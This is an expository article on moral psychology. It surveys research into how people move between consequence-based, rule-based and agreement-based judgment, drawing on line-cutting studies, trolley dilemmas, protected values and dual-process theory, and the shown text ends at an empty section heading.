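# How People Shift Between Moral Frameworks Across Situations

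## Three ways of judging, and what counts as a shift between them

People judging whether an act is right, wrong or permissible chiefly consider how much good or harm it does, whether it breaks a rule, and whether those it affects would accept it. Philosophers have built rival theories on each of these considerations. Ordinary people rarely hold to one theory, and the same person may condemn one lie because lying is wrong and excuse another because it spared somebody pain. Psychologists, philosophers and economists have studied this variation with invented dilemmas, surveys, observed choices and repeated questioning of the same people. They disagree about what causes it and whether it is a sensible response to differences between situations or a sign that many people have no settled moral view.

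### Cutting in line

A traveller asks to go to the front of the airport security line because her flight leaves in 20 minutes. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) put this case and 24 others like it to 301 online participants. Each participant judged the cases from one setting, which was an airport, a deli or a bathroom. There are three different ways to decide whether the traveller may cut.

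Consequence-based judgment means judging an act by the good and harm it produces. Someone who judges this way compares a missed flight with the minute or two everyone else loses, and lets her through. If ten of the people ahead also had flights about to leave, the answer might change. Many studies call this "utilitarian" judgment, after the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, counting everyone's equally.

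Rule-based judgment means judging an act by whether that kind of act is forbidden, required or permitted. The usual rule of a line is first come, first served, and going to the front breaks it no matter when the flight leaves. Rules can include exceptions. A deli customer who has dropped his spoon can probably ask for another without waiting, perhaps because the rule covers only people who want the main thing the line is for. The traveller wants security screening, which is the main thing her line is for, so she would have to wait even under this refined rule. The matching family of theories is deontology, which holds that duties, rights and prohibitions can make an act wrong even when it would do more good than harm.

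Agreement-based judgment means judging an act by whether the people it affects agree to it, or would agree to it. The traveller can ask the others in line. When asking is impractical, a person can imagine what everyone involved would settle on if they could negotiate, which psychologists call virtual bargaining. Few travellers are about to miss a flight, and anyone in the line might be one of them next month, so the others have reason to accept the exception. A person can also universalize, which means considering what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. If everyone with a flight in three hours went to the front, there would be no line left. The related philosophical theory is contractualism. T. M. Scanlon tests conduct by whether anyone could reasonably reject it, and John Rawls by what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society.

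Two of these ways of judging favour the traveller, so they are easy to confuse. Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational contractualism*, distinguish them with an example in which two people must divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person yields $20, the largest possible total, but gives the first person no reason to agree. A standard solution in bargaining theory, from the mathematician John Nash, is the split with the largest product of the two gains. If the first person receives *x* tokens, that product is *x* × 2(10 − *x*), which peaks at *x* = 5. This even split lowers the total to $15 but leaves both people better off.

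Approval in the line-cutting study varied by degrees from case to case. Participants were therefore not applying a flat ban on cutting, which would have produced near-unanimous refusals, or the refined rule about the line's main purpose, which would have sorted the cases cleanly into allowed and forbidden. They also rated each case on several scales, and the universalization rating tracked their verdicts most closely. The worse they thought things would be if everyone in that situation cut, the less willing they were to allow it. This is some evidence for agreement-based judgment, but it is weaker than it looks, because Awad and colleagues asked how much better or worse off people would be, and someone thinking purely about consequences could have given the same answer.

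### The switch and footbridge cases

Much of the research uses graver and stranger situations than a deli line, such as sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. The two best-known examples involve a runaway trolley heading for five people. In the switch case, someone can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. His body will stop the trolley, and he will die.

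Both acts kill one person and save five, yet people judge them very differently. *Moral Judgment and Deontology* (May, 2014) reviews a study by Marc Hauser and colleagues in which 85% of thousands of participants considered it permissible to divert the trolley, but only 12% considered it permissible to push the man. Researchers commonly call approval of the sacrifice "utilitarian" and disapproval "deontological". By those labels, most people appear to reason from consequences when judging the switch case and from a rule when judging the bridge case.

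Agreement-based judgment gives no single answer here. If six people did not know which of them would be on the bridge, they would all do better under a policy of pushing, since each would have a five-in-six chance of living, but the man actually on the bridge would presumably reject that policy.

The labels also fit awkwardly with the history of the trolley cases. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, notes that the philosophers who introduced the cases were working on a puzzle within deontological ethics. They assumed utilitarianism was false and wanted to know which rule about harming would permit the diversion but forbid the push. They thought a believer in rules would ordinarily approve of the diversion.

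### "Utilitarian" answers without utilitarianism

A utilitarian thinks that diverting the trolley is obligatory, since it leads to the better outcome. In *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, Sheskin and Baumard (2016) ran a series of experiments, each with 100 American participants, to test whether ordinary people agree. When asked whether diverting the trolley was morally acceptable, 70% said yes, but only 36% of a separate group said it was morally *required*. When the side track was empty, 92% called the diversion required, so participants were willing to call some diversions obligatory. In another version, one person stood on each track. Standard utilitarianism is indifferent between two equal outcomes, but only 28% found it acceptable to swap one death for another. Different people answered each version, so these figures cannot show how many individuals think the diversion is acceptable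 but optional.

Kahane's explanation is that everyday morality already includes a duty to prevent harm and treats saving five as better than saving one. It also includes rules about lying, promising, fairness and family, any of which can outweigh the others in a particular case. Utilitarianism differs by demanding that people always maximize welfare and count a stranger's welfare equally with a daughter's. A person can approve of diverting a trolley without accepting either demand. Kahane and Shackel (2010), in *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement*, describe this as the difference between conforming to a theory and following it. Someone who would push one man to save five, but not to save two, still believes in the prohibition on killing and thinks that five lives outweigh it.

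*Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, which proposes a two-part account of utilitarian thinking, reports that people who approve of sacrifices in dilemmas are no more likely, and sometimes less likely, to show impartial concern for others, as measured by willingness to give money to the poor abroad or by identification with all of humanity. People who score high on psychopathy also give more "utilitarian" answers than others. In *Moral-Dilemma Judgments*, Gawronski, Ng and Dale think it much more likely that such people do not mind causing harm than that they care about the greater good. The standard dilemma cannot separate these possibilities, because approving of the sacrifice and setting aside the rule against it are the same response.

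### A changed verdict and a changed framework

The same difficulty affects any attempt to read a shift of framework from a shift of verdict. As Kahane and Shackel point out, one verdict can follow from many different sets of moral beliefs, and one set of moral beliefs can lead to opposite verdicts when the believer's view of the facts differs. A simple model makes the point exact. Suppose a person gives each act a score,

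score = (*g* × net lives saved) + (*a* × readiness of those affected to agree) − (*r* × seriousness of the rule broken),

and approves when the score is above zero. The weights *g*, *a* and *r* are how much each kind of consideration counts for that person. To keep the arithmetic short, let *a* be 0 and the other two 1. Each trolley case saves four lives on balance. If diverting a trolley onto someone is a breach of size 2, and pushing someone in front of it a breach of size 6, then the switch case scores 2 and the footbridge case −2. The person approves of one act and condemns the other, and the weights have not moved. The same person would refuse to swap one life for one, as most of Sheskin and Baumard's participants did.

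A framework shift is a change in the kind of consideration that decides the judgment. In the model, the weights would have to change between cases, as when the thought of pushing a man makes someone stop considering how many lives are at stake and *g* falls to zero. Fixed and changed weights lead to the same judgment with five people on the track, but to different judgments when there are more. With fixed weights, the person would push one man to save eight, for a score of 1, while someone who had stopped counting lives would refuse however many could be saved. Evidence of a shift is therefore a detail that affects a person's judgment in one setting but not in another. A framework can also change while the verdict stays the same, for instance if someone lets a diabetic customer cut the line on Monday because she needs sugar and on Tuesday because everyone waiting would agree to it.

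A shift between frameworks can still be orderly. Awad and colleagues describe an imaginary traveller, John, who follows a rule at the airport: for security reasons, he never lets anyone cut ahead of him, whatever his own schedule. Elsewhere, he usually lets people in when he is on time and refuses when he is late. Awad and colleagues can express both patterns as one conditional ranking that stays the same across situations.

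Averages over many people can hide shifts, or look like a compromise that nobody holds. White, Bhui and colleagues (2024), in *Moral flexibility in applying queuing norms can be explained by contractualist principles*, asked adults about children cutting a classroom snack line. They predicted the share of approving answers mainly from how much self-interested people who queue repeatedly would gain from allowing such cuts, and from whether the child would get a snack by cutting. With the weights held constant across all the stories, the predictions correlated above 0.9 with average verdicts. But the model treats every participant as making the same calculation, which White and colleagues consider unlikely because individual answers differed so widely. If half of a group judged by a rule and half by consequences, the average could look like one person weighing both.

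The wording of a question can also affect the answers. Kahane and Shackel cite an experiment on footbridge-type dilemmas in which 69% of participants judged the acts wrong, which suggests that about 31% thought them permissible, but only 8% said they would perform them. A person can think an act permissible and still decline to do it, so such a gap need not involve a change of moral view.

Theorists also disagree about how fundamentally the three ways of judging differ. Levine and colleagues argue that consequence-based and rule-based judgment are often less effortful substitutes for working out what everyone would agree to. If they are right, a person who moves from a rule to a calculation of welfare may have changed shortcuts while keeping the same aim. Lloyd (2026) replies in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that rival theories built on rules or consequences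 can explain more of the same judgments than Levine and colleagues allow.

### Four tests of "stable and principled"

When we call someone's pattern of judgment stable and principled, we make several claims, any of which could be false on its own. For example, if a man always lets his friends cut the line and never lets strangers do so, his judgment is perfectly stable, but most people in the line would still say he had no real principle.

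One requirement is that people give the same answer to the same case on different days. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, compare moral judgment with taste. Nobody objects when a diner orders pasta one evening and pizza the next, but someone who calls capital punishment immoral on Monday and acceptable on Tuesday, having learned nothing in between, may be accused of inconsistency. Two incompatible judgments of the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct. Many philosophers would, however, welcome a change of mind in response to an argument. Repeating a case also provides a check on all the other kinds of evidence here, because if people often reverse themselves on an identical case, some of the differences between their answers to two different cases will also be noise.

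Judgments should also change when cases differ in morally relevant ways and stay the same otherwise. It is reasonable to break a promise when keeping it would cause great harm and to keep another that hurts nobody. But people often disagree about which differences are relevant. The psychologist Joshua Greene is best known for dual-process theory, which holds that a fast automatic process and a slow deliberate one can pull moral judgment in different directions. He considers physical contact with the victim morally irrelevant, and Gawronski and colleagues describe how he uses the footbridge results to argue that rule-based judgment is unreliable. May instead takes the influence of contact, intention and similar features as a sign that people care how involved an agent is in bringing about a harm, and many deontologists would defend caring about that. The test is easier to apply to features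 that nobody defends as relevant, such as the order in which a researcher presents the cases. Sheskin and Baumard gave each participant only one version because order affects answers to trolley dilemmas, among professional philosophers as well as everyone else.

Another question is whether a person's choices fit one ranking. Someone who prefers act A to B and B to C should not prefer C to A. Economists have formal checks for this, such as the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which can show whether any single ranking could have produced a set of choices. John would pass despite his different verdicts, because his ranking takes the setting into account. But a strict follower of rules could also pass without considering anyone's welfare, since a utility scale, as Levine and colleagues observe, can merely summarize any coherent set of choices. And if every small difference in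 circumstances creates a new option, no set of choices could fail. *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* raises the more radical possibility that people construct their moral preferences in the moment, influenced by feedback and by how a researcher elicits them. On that view, switching is not necessarily an error, but there may be no standing ranking for the choices to fit.

The last test is whether the person endorses the pattern on reflection. Philosophers use a method called reflective equilibrium, in which a person goes back and forth between judgments of particular cases and general principles, revising either until they cohere. A person who learns that she would divert the trolley but not push the man might defend the difference, or might decide that one of her answers was a mistake. Her defence alone would not prove much, since people often don't know what drove a judgment and come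 up with a justification afterwards. Lombrozo (2009), in *The Role of Moral Commitments in Moral Judgment*, explored a middle position, in which people's general moral commitments shape their judgments but people don't apply them explicitly and consistently. If so, a sincere statement of principle is informative but may not match the person's judgments of the cases it is supposed to cover, and what she changes when shown the mismatch is better evidence.

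## Dilemma experiments that change one feature at a time

The switch and footbridge cases differ in several ways. The man on the bridge is the means of stopping the trolley, while the person on the side track dies as a side effect of diverting it. Pushing also involves bodily contact, and it endangers someone who had been safe. Any of these differences might explain why most people approve of diverting the trolley but condemn pushing the man. To find out which ones matter, psychologists write pairs of stories that differ in only one feature and compare people's answers.

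The versions of a dilemma also have to match in wording. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) found that a change of wording alone could alter people's decisions, although the effects were sometimes small or absent. For example, people are more willing to divert a trolley when the question mentions saving five people than when it mentions killing one.

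### Action, means and force

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, compared 18 matched pairs of life-and-death stories. Four of the stories involve a runaway boxcar heading for five people. Evan can pull a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into its path, so that hitting him slows it down. Jeff can get the same result by *not* pulling a lever that would keep the man from falling. Frank can push the man off the footbridge. Dennis can pull a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track but also drops a man in front of it there. Unlike Jeff, Evan acts; unlike Frank, he does not touch the man; and unlike Dennis, he needs the man's body to save the five.

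The 332 participants, who were visitors to a research website, rated each choice from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). On average, they rated Evan's act 0.70 points lower than Jeff's omission, 0.50 lower than Dennis's diversion and 1.07 higher than Frank's push. The differences in the other pairs were in the same direction, and 17 of the 18 differences were statistically significant. The table shows the range for each feature. The effect size, *d*, is the average difference divided by a measure of how much that difference varied from person to person. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

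| What makes the harm seem worse | Difference on the 7-point scale | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Acting, compared with failing to act | 0.26 to 1.69 | 0.13 to 0.84 |
| Harming as a means, compared with a side effect | 0.24 to 1.12 | 0.15 to 0.70 |
| Touching the victim, compared with not touching | 0.10 to 1.07 | 0.07 to 0.62 |

Every feature mattered much more in some stories than in others, so none makes an act seem worse by a fixed amount. May adds that people who see both stories in a pair might guess what the researchers are looking for, and that a half-point shift on a scale need not change anyone's judgment from "right" to "wrong".

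Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, avoided both problems by asking whether each act was permissible and comparing only people's first answers. Their large web study, the source of May's approval rates for the switch and footbridge cases, also includes a pair of cases designed to isolate the effect of using harm as a means. In the loop case, the side track curves back to the main line, so the trolley would still reach the five if the body of the man on the side track did not stop it. In the matching case, a heavy object behind the man would stop the trolley anyway, so his death is a side effect. In the loop case, 56% of people approved of diverting the trolley, compared with 72% in the matching case. This 16-point gap is about a fifth of the gap between the switch and footbridge cases.

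The true gap may be smaller than 16 points. Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, list two later experiments that found no gap. In one, 89% approved of the diversion in both cases, and in the other, 77% did. Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, also found no difference. They suspect the original gap came from the wording, which called the man a "heavy object" in the loop case but not in the comparison case.

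Greene and colleagues also doubt that touch is what bothers people about the push. They gave participants recruited in public places in New York and Boston one of four stories in which Joe sends a workman off the footbridge. Joe pushes him by hand, pushes him with a pole, opens a trapdoor with a switch near the workman, or opens it with a distant switch. Ratings of the hand and the pole did not differ reliably, and neither did ratings of the two switches. But participants found the pole less acceptable than the nearby switch (*d* = 0.40). Greene and colleagues conclude that people object to *personal force*, meaning force on the victim that comes from the agent's own muscles. Shooting someone does not involve personal force, because an explosion drives the bullet.

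A different set of stories gave the same result. In these, the only way to save five drowning swimmers is to lighten a speedboat by removing a passenger who cannot swim. On the seven-point scale, pushing him out by hand averaged 2.28 and pushing him with an oar 2.33, while accelerating to make him fall off the back averaged 3.3.

However, force does not always make people judge an act more harshly. In another of their experiments, Joe has to cross a narrow footbridge to reach the switch that will save the five, and a man is in the way. Participants who read that Joe would knock the man off by running into him found this about as acceptable as diverting a trolley. Those who read that Joe would have to shove him aside were more critical. Greene and colleagues then reanalysed the stories from the 2006 study. In stories with personal force, ratings averaged 2.92 for harm as a means and 4.53 for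 harm as a side effect. Without force, the averages were 3.58 and 4.25. In these stories, unlike in the trolley experiment, people judged harm as a means more harshly even without force. In both sets of results, they were harshest when an agent deliberately used force on someone to achieve a goal.

This pattern is a problem for any account that gives each feature a constant weight. If force simply made an act worse, it would also have lowered the ratings of acts that caused harm as a side effect, and it did not. But people need not have changed frameworks between stories, because a single rule against using one's strength to harm somebody for a purpose would produce the same ratings.

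Feltz and May combined 101 comparisons of harm as a means with harm as a side effect, covering 24,058 participants. The distinction had a modest effect on judgment without personal contact, and a larger one when the harm as a means involved contact. In studies where different people rated the two cases, the average difference was 0.99 standard deviations with contact and 0.41 without. Where the same people rated both, it was 0.71 with contact and 0.24 without. In yes-or-no studies without contact, the odds of approving were about 2.2 times as high for side effects.

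The larger figures are harder to interpret. Feltz and May counted a study as involving contact if contact was present in the means case and absent from the side-effect case, so those figures combine the effects of contact and means. Unlike Greene and colleagues' experiments, which varied force and purpose separately, they cannot show that one effect magnifies the other. The "contact" category also includes both touch and muscular force.

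Feltz and May consider several explanations for the pattern. One is that contact helps people notice that the agent is using the victim, without itself being a reason to judge the act worse. Another, from Greene's later work, is that people have an alarm reaction to typical violence, which combines purpose, action and force. This explanation fits the footbridge results well, but it fits less well with a milder example in which spilled bleach is flowing towards five rare books. Many people think it worse to block the bleach with someone else's book than to divert it towards that book, though neither choice is violent. Feltz and May had too few studies of this kind to test the explanation properly.

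### Rules that yield when the stakes rise

The number of lives stays the same in all these pairs. Raising it shows whether people who refuse to harm one person still consider how many others would be saved. Bartels (2008), in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, gave 71 undergraduates 14 dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby whose noise would bring soldiers to a hidden group. Six people were at risk in the standard version of each dilemma and 20 in the high-stakes version. A vivid version kept the number at six but added a sentence or two describing the harm, such as how the baby struggled to breathe. On a scale from 0 (no) to 1 (yes), willingness to do the harm averaged 0.45 in the standard versions, 0.54 in the high-stakes versions and 0.37 in the vivid versions, so the two changes had effects of similar size in opposite directions.

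The kind of act mattered more than either. Willingness to push the man off the footbridge averaged 0.27 even with 20 people at risk, while willingness to flip the switch averaged 0.73 with only six at risk. Participants who agreed more strongly with general principles, such as never harming another person, were also less willing to make these sacrifices overall (a correlation of −0.32).

Far higher stakes change most people's minds. In *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, Nichols and Mallon asked separately whether an act breaks a moral rule and whether it is wrong all things considered, two questions that most dilemma studies merge. As Bartels reports, one of their cases involved a virus that would kill billions of people unless someone pushed a man to his death. Of the participants, 68% said that pushing him broke a moral rule, but only 24% said it was wrong overall. At least 44% must therefore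 have still recognized the rule while judging that breaking it was not wrong overall.

Nichols and Mallon argue against explaining the trolley results by emotion alone. They found a similar gap between judgments of switch-like and footbridge-like cases in versions with very little emotional force. On their account, people's verdicts depend on whether an act breaks a rule, how its costs and benefits compare, and how they react to it emotionally. They also point out that people in a culture with no rule against circumcising babies generally consider it permissible, even though it is a direct, bodily harm.

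Someone who sets aside a moral rule to prevent a catastrophe has not necessarily shifted frameworks. In the scoring model, a person whose weights never change will approve of any act once it saves enough lives. The legal philosopher Charles Fried, whom Bartels quotes, thought instead that the catastrophic is a distinct category in which ordinary judgments of right and wrong no longer apply, and that an exception for it does not make morality a matter of degree elsewhere. Someone who thinks like Fried does shift frameworks at some point. To tell these two kinds of people apart, a researcher would have to ask the same person about many levels of stakes and see whether approval rises steadily or jumps. Group averages would not settle the question, because averaging people who each jump at a different number also produces a smooth rise.

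### Protected values

Some people refuse on principle to trade a particular value for anything else, and psychologists call such a value *protected* or *sacred*. Researchers usually test for this by asking people to choose among three statements about an act such as causing the extinction of a fish species: I do not object to it, it is acceptable if the benefits are great enough, or it is unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. Anyone who chooses the last statement has a protected value.

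Bartels (2007), in *Accounting for Some of the Flexibility of Morally-Motivated Judgment and Decision Making*, describes an experiment by Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron in which opening a dam would save 20 species of fish upstream but kill two species downstream. People with a protected value were less likely to open the dam, and some said they would not cause the loss of even one species to save the 20. Bartels adds that people with protected values are more likely than others to call the extinction of one species just as wrong as the extinction of five. He finds this puzzling because people who cherish something should care more than others about how much of it survives.

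He mentions two explanations in which people are still thinking about consequences, which would make these refusals less rigid than they look. People may believe that sticking to the rule gives better results in the long run, or they may not believe that the fish upstream would really die.

Evidence also suggests that the refusals depend on how the question is asked. Bartels and Douglas Medin found that people with protected values paid less attention to outcomes than others did when questions about such trade-offs focused on whether to take a harmful action, but more when the questions focused on the losses the action would prevent. In a later pair of studies, Bartels had participants evaluate officials who either did some damage to prevent worse or let the worse damage happen. Participants who considered only one decision approved less of doing harm if they endorsed moral rules against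 it. When participants saw both decisions together, their approval depended on the total harm, and the difference between doing and allowing no longer had an effect. That would fit a framework shift, although the two settings involved different people.

People also treat a sacred value differently depending on what it is traded against. In *Moral Dilemmas*, Demaree-Cotton and Kahane describe research by Philip Tetlock and colleagues on two kinds of trade-off. A *taboo* trade-off sacrifices a sacred value for an ordinary one, as when a hospital denies somebody life-saving treatment because it costs too much, and most people condemn it. A *tragic* trade-off sets sacred values against each other, as when a hospital director has one liver and two boys who will die without it. People find such choices hard and are outraged by anyone who finds them easy, but they can't avoid them by refusing to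 trade, because a boy will die either way. The principle that "you can't put a price on human life" rules out selling the liver to the highest bidder, but it doesn't help the director choose between the boys.

### Who is harmed and who benefits

Trolley stories usually involve anonymous strangers, which keeps loyalty and prejudice out of the results but also removes much of what people ordinarily care about. Petrinovich, O'Neill and Jorgensen (1993), in *An empirical study of moral intuitions*, gave university students two dilemmas and varied who would live and who would die. The strongest influences were whether the potential victims were human, whether they held abhorrent political views (the example was Nazis) and whether they were relatives. The number of individuals mattered less, and action versus inaction had only a weak influence.

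In ordinary life, the relationship between two people also affects what they owe each other. A restaurant owner may present a bill after dinner, but a mother who bills her children has misunderstood their relationship. In *Moral Psychology Is Relationship Regulation* (2011), Tage Rai and Alan Fiske use examples like this to argue that moral duties come from four basic kinds of relationship, and that an act required in one kind may be an offence in another. In a close-knit group, people are supposed to share and to protect one another. In a hierarchy, subordinates owe respect and superiors owe guidance and protection. Equals are supposed to return favours and take turns, and people in a market-like relationship should get benefits in proportion to what they put in.

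In *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) asked 423 Americans how far people in various relationships, such as siblings, housemates and romantic partners, should provide care, defer to authority, keep track of favours or have a sexual bond. They then used these expectations to predict how wrong another 1,320 Americans would consider particular acts within each relationship. The predictions were more accurate than those based on genetic relatedness, emotional closeness or how much the two people depended on each other.

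A person might condemn a woman for refusing to look after her sick brother but excuse her for refusing to look after a sick housemate, without changing moral frameworks. Both verdicts could come from one set of rules about who owes care to whom. They could also come from a judgment about what siblings and housemates would agree to expect of each other, or from a belief that the brother has nobody else and will suffer more.

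The difference between human and animal victims looks more like a change of framework. The philosopher Robert Nozick discussed the position "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", on which we may sacrifice an animal whenever this does more good than harm but may never use a human in that way. Caviola, Kahane and colleagues (2021) used the phrase as the title of a paper reporting ten studies with 4,662 participants. People were more willing to harm a few animals to save a larger number than to do the same with humans. This was partly because they thought animals suffer less and have simpler minds. But the difference remained when the researchers described animals with greater capacities than some of the humans, which points to a bias in favour of our own species.

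Caviola and colleagues found that people were most reluctant to sacrifice humans, followed by dogs, chimpanzees, pigs and inanimate objects. They do not think people have one moral theory for humans and another for animals. The pattern looks like a single prohibition that weakens as people value the victim less. Under the scoring model, if people merely valued pigs at a tenth of the human rate, the good of saving five pigs and the wrong of killing one would both shrink to a tenth, and the verdict would stay the same. Approval can rise only if the prohibition weakens faster than the value of the lives saved. People must therefore care enough about pigs to want more of them to live, but object much less to using one to save the others than they would if the victim were human.

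### Finding the reason behind a feature

A matched pair of stories can show that personal force affects judgment, but people may be sensitive to force for different reasons. One person may follow a rule against attacking people, while another may be thinking about consequences and doubt that a human body can stop a trolley. To check for such doubts, Greene and colleagues asked participants how likely the plan was to turn out as described. Those who expected a worse outcome gave lower ratings. Force still made a difference after the researchers accounted for these expectations, but they acknowledge that people may adjust their estimates to justify a verdict they have already reached. Agreement-based judgment is even harder to detect because nobody in these stories asks the man on the bridge what he would accept.

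People can explain the effect of some features better than others. Cushman and colleagues showed participants pairs of stories that they had rated differently and asked them to explain why. For action and omission, 81% of the explanations could account for the ratings. For touching the victim, 60% could, though participants who named this feature were often unwilling to defend it as morally relevant. For means and side effects, only 32% could. In another 22% of the explanations for those pairs, people said they were unsure how to justify their answers, and in 17% they denied that the stories differed morally. The distinction between means and side effects influenced these people's judgments even though most of them couldn't state it. Even a good explanation doesn't prove how someone reached their ratings, because a person who sees two stories side by side can work out a rule on the spot.

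The features may also affect moral judgment indirectly. Cushman and Young (2011) found that whether someone acts or fails to act changes people's views about who caused an outcome, and whether a harm is a means or a side effect changes their views about what the person intended. Both effects also occur in non-moral cases, so people may not need a special rule about omissions or side effects. A general objection to causing harm on purpose would be enough, combined with ordinary ideas about cause and intention. May describes an experiment that shows how strongly intention counts. Grace puts a white powder in a friend's coffee. Participants tended to call this wrong if she believed the powder was poison, even when it was sugar and the friend was fine, and permissible if she believed it was sugar, even when the friend died.

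Gawronski and colleagues emphasize another weakness of standard dilemmas. Saving more people nearly always requires acting, and obeying the rule nearly always means doing nothing. A participant who refuses to push the man may believe in a rule against killing, or may prefer to stay out of such a strange and serious situation. Researchers can separate these two explanations by using dilemmas in which a rule requires action, or in which acting would do more harm than good.

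## Experiments on speed, effort and emotion

Joshua Greene's dual-process theory seeks to explain why most people condemn the push in the footbridge case. The thought of shoving someone to his death triggers a quick, automatic bad feeling that people often cannot explain. A deliberate process compares one death with five and favours pushing. People approve of pushing only if deliberation overrides the feeling, which takes time and effort. The switch case triggers little or no such feeling, so most people judge it by the number of lives.

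According to this theory, whether someone shifts from following a rule to weighing consequences depends on how strong a feeling the case arouses and how much the person thinks. Psychologists can test this by giving people extra time, which should make their judgments more consequence-based, or by hurrying or distracting them, which should make their judgments less so.

### The founding evidence

Greene and four collaborators published the first brain-imaging evidence in 2001. They compared "personal" dilemmas such as the footbridge case, in which someone directly does serious bodily harm to a particular person, with "impersonal" ones such as the switch case. According to *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025), a critical review of the theory, personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas that researchers then associated with emotion, and impersonal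 dilemmas produced more in areas associated with working memory. People were also slow to call a personal harm appropriate, which Greene's team attributed to the effort of overcoming their emotional response.

Differences between stories cannot show that people who approve of a sacrifice think differently from people who refuse, so in 2004 the team compared the two answers to difficult personal dilemmas, such as whether to smother the crying baby. People who approved had more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area involved in abstract reasoning and self-control. Difficult dilemmas also produced more activity than easy ones in the anterior cingulate cortex, which the team believed detects conflict. Quinlan and Cohen object that these areas take part in many kinds of thinking, so researchers cannot tell from their activity which kind is occurring. They add that one area associated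 with emotion was *more* active when people approved of the sacrifice.

McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that a few stories, describing actions that nearly everyone quickly condemned, had produced the difference in response times. Greene (2009) conceded that they had overturned his interpretation of those data, but argued that newer experiments and studies of patients still supported the theory.

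In one of those experiments, from 2008, 82 students judged personal dilemmas with or without having to watch for a particular digit in a stream of numbers. Psychologists call this kind of distraction *cognitive load*. It added about three-quarters of a second to the time students took to approve of a sacrifice but did not slow their refusals. However, it did not change how many sacrifices they approved of.

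In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues tested six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area important for emotional responses. In difficult personal dilemmas, these patients approved of harming one person to save others more often than people without such damage did. Greene's explanation is that they lacked the emotional response that normally leads people to reject such harm. Critics replied that the damage extended to a frontal area he had linked to overriding that response, so his theory should have predicted fewer approvals. Greene answered that people without the response have nothing to override.

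The patients' answers suggest that emotion contributes to refusing a sacrifice, but they don't test the theory's other claim, that reasoning leads people to accept one. Someone who feels no alarm might approve of pushing the man without much thought. Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020) defend the theory in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, but they consider the evidence about reasoning far less consistent than the evidence about emotion.

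### Values learned for actions and for outcomes

In 2013, the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett separately proposed a more precise version of the theory. They drew on reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn from reward and punishment. A learner can evaluate an act in two ways.

The cheaper way is to store a value for the act itself and adjust it after each experience:

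new value = old value + *α* × (reward − old value),

where *α*, a number between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning. Suppose a child starts with no feelings about pushing people, so the value is 0, and each push earns a scolding worth −10. If *α* is 0.5, the value falls to −5 after one scolding, −7.5 after two and −8.75 after three. The stored number contains no information about *why* pushing was bad. It therefore stays negative on a footbridge, where pushing would save five lives. Most people have no similar history with switches.

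The more demanding way is to forecast what the act would lead to:

value of act = sum of (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome).

Cushman and Crockett attribute rule-based judgment to the stored values of actions and consequence-based judgment to forecasts of outcomes. If pushing leads to one death and standing still leads to five, consequence-based judgment favors pushing. Both kinds of judgment involve emotion, because even a forecast cannot guide a choice unless the person cares about the outcomes.

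This version also explains why damage to the hippocampus, an area important for imagining scenes, might lead people to give more rule-based answers, which the original theory did not obviously predict. People who have trouble imagining outcomes should rely more on stored values. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene cites research in which patients with this damage gave more rule-based answers than other people, although another study of such patients casts doubt on this finding.

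If Cushman and Crockett are right, many judgments that look like applications of a moral rule are closer to habits. That would help explain why participants in the matched-story experiments often could not justify the distinctions they made. But even if people learned to dislike shoving others by being scolded for it, the rule against shoving may still be a good one, since the scolding may have been for good reasons.

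### First answers and response times

Under the original theory, people in the footbridge case must get past a rule-based reaction before they approve of pushing, so approvals should take longer. Simply comparing response times cannot test this, because people also hesitate over answers that are unusual for them. Someone who nearly always refuses will probably be slow when she does approve, whatever process is at work.

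Jonathan Baron and Burcu Gürçay found a way around the problem. They estimated each person's tendency to approve of sacrifices (*A*) and each dilemma's tendency to make people refuse (*D*), using the formula

probability of approving = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*A* − *D*)).

When *A* equals *D*, the probability is one-half, so neither answer is unusual for that person. If approving required an extra step, it would still take longer at this point, but in their 2017 reanalysis of 26 data sets, approvals and refusals took equally long.

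Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested whether people who favour the sacrifice do so by deliberating and correcting an initial rule-based reaction. Participants answered each dilemma quickly while remembering a pattern of dots, then answered again with no load or time limit. In over 70% of the cases in which people chose the greater good in their second answer, they had already chosen it in their first. This is evidence against the correction account, which predicts that they would usually have opposed the sacrifice at first. Some may have managed to deliberate despite the load, since comparing five lives with one is easy, but most did not need the extra time to reach a consequence-based answer.

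Greene accepted much of this in 2023. He now thinks that neither process is reliably faster and that both answers can come to mind quickly. He still maintains, mainly on the basis of the studies of brain damage, that different processes produce the two answers. This revised theory is consistent with the evidence on response times, but it gives less reason to expect that people will favour consequences when they have more time. Compromise judgments, which partly satisfy both considerations, are also hard to explain if one process must override the other.

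### Adding and removing time to think

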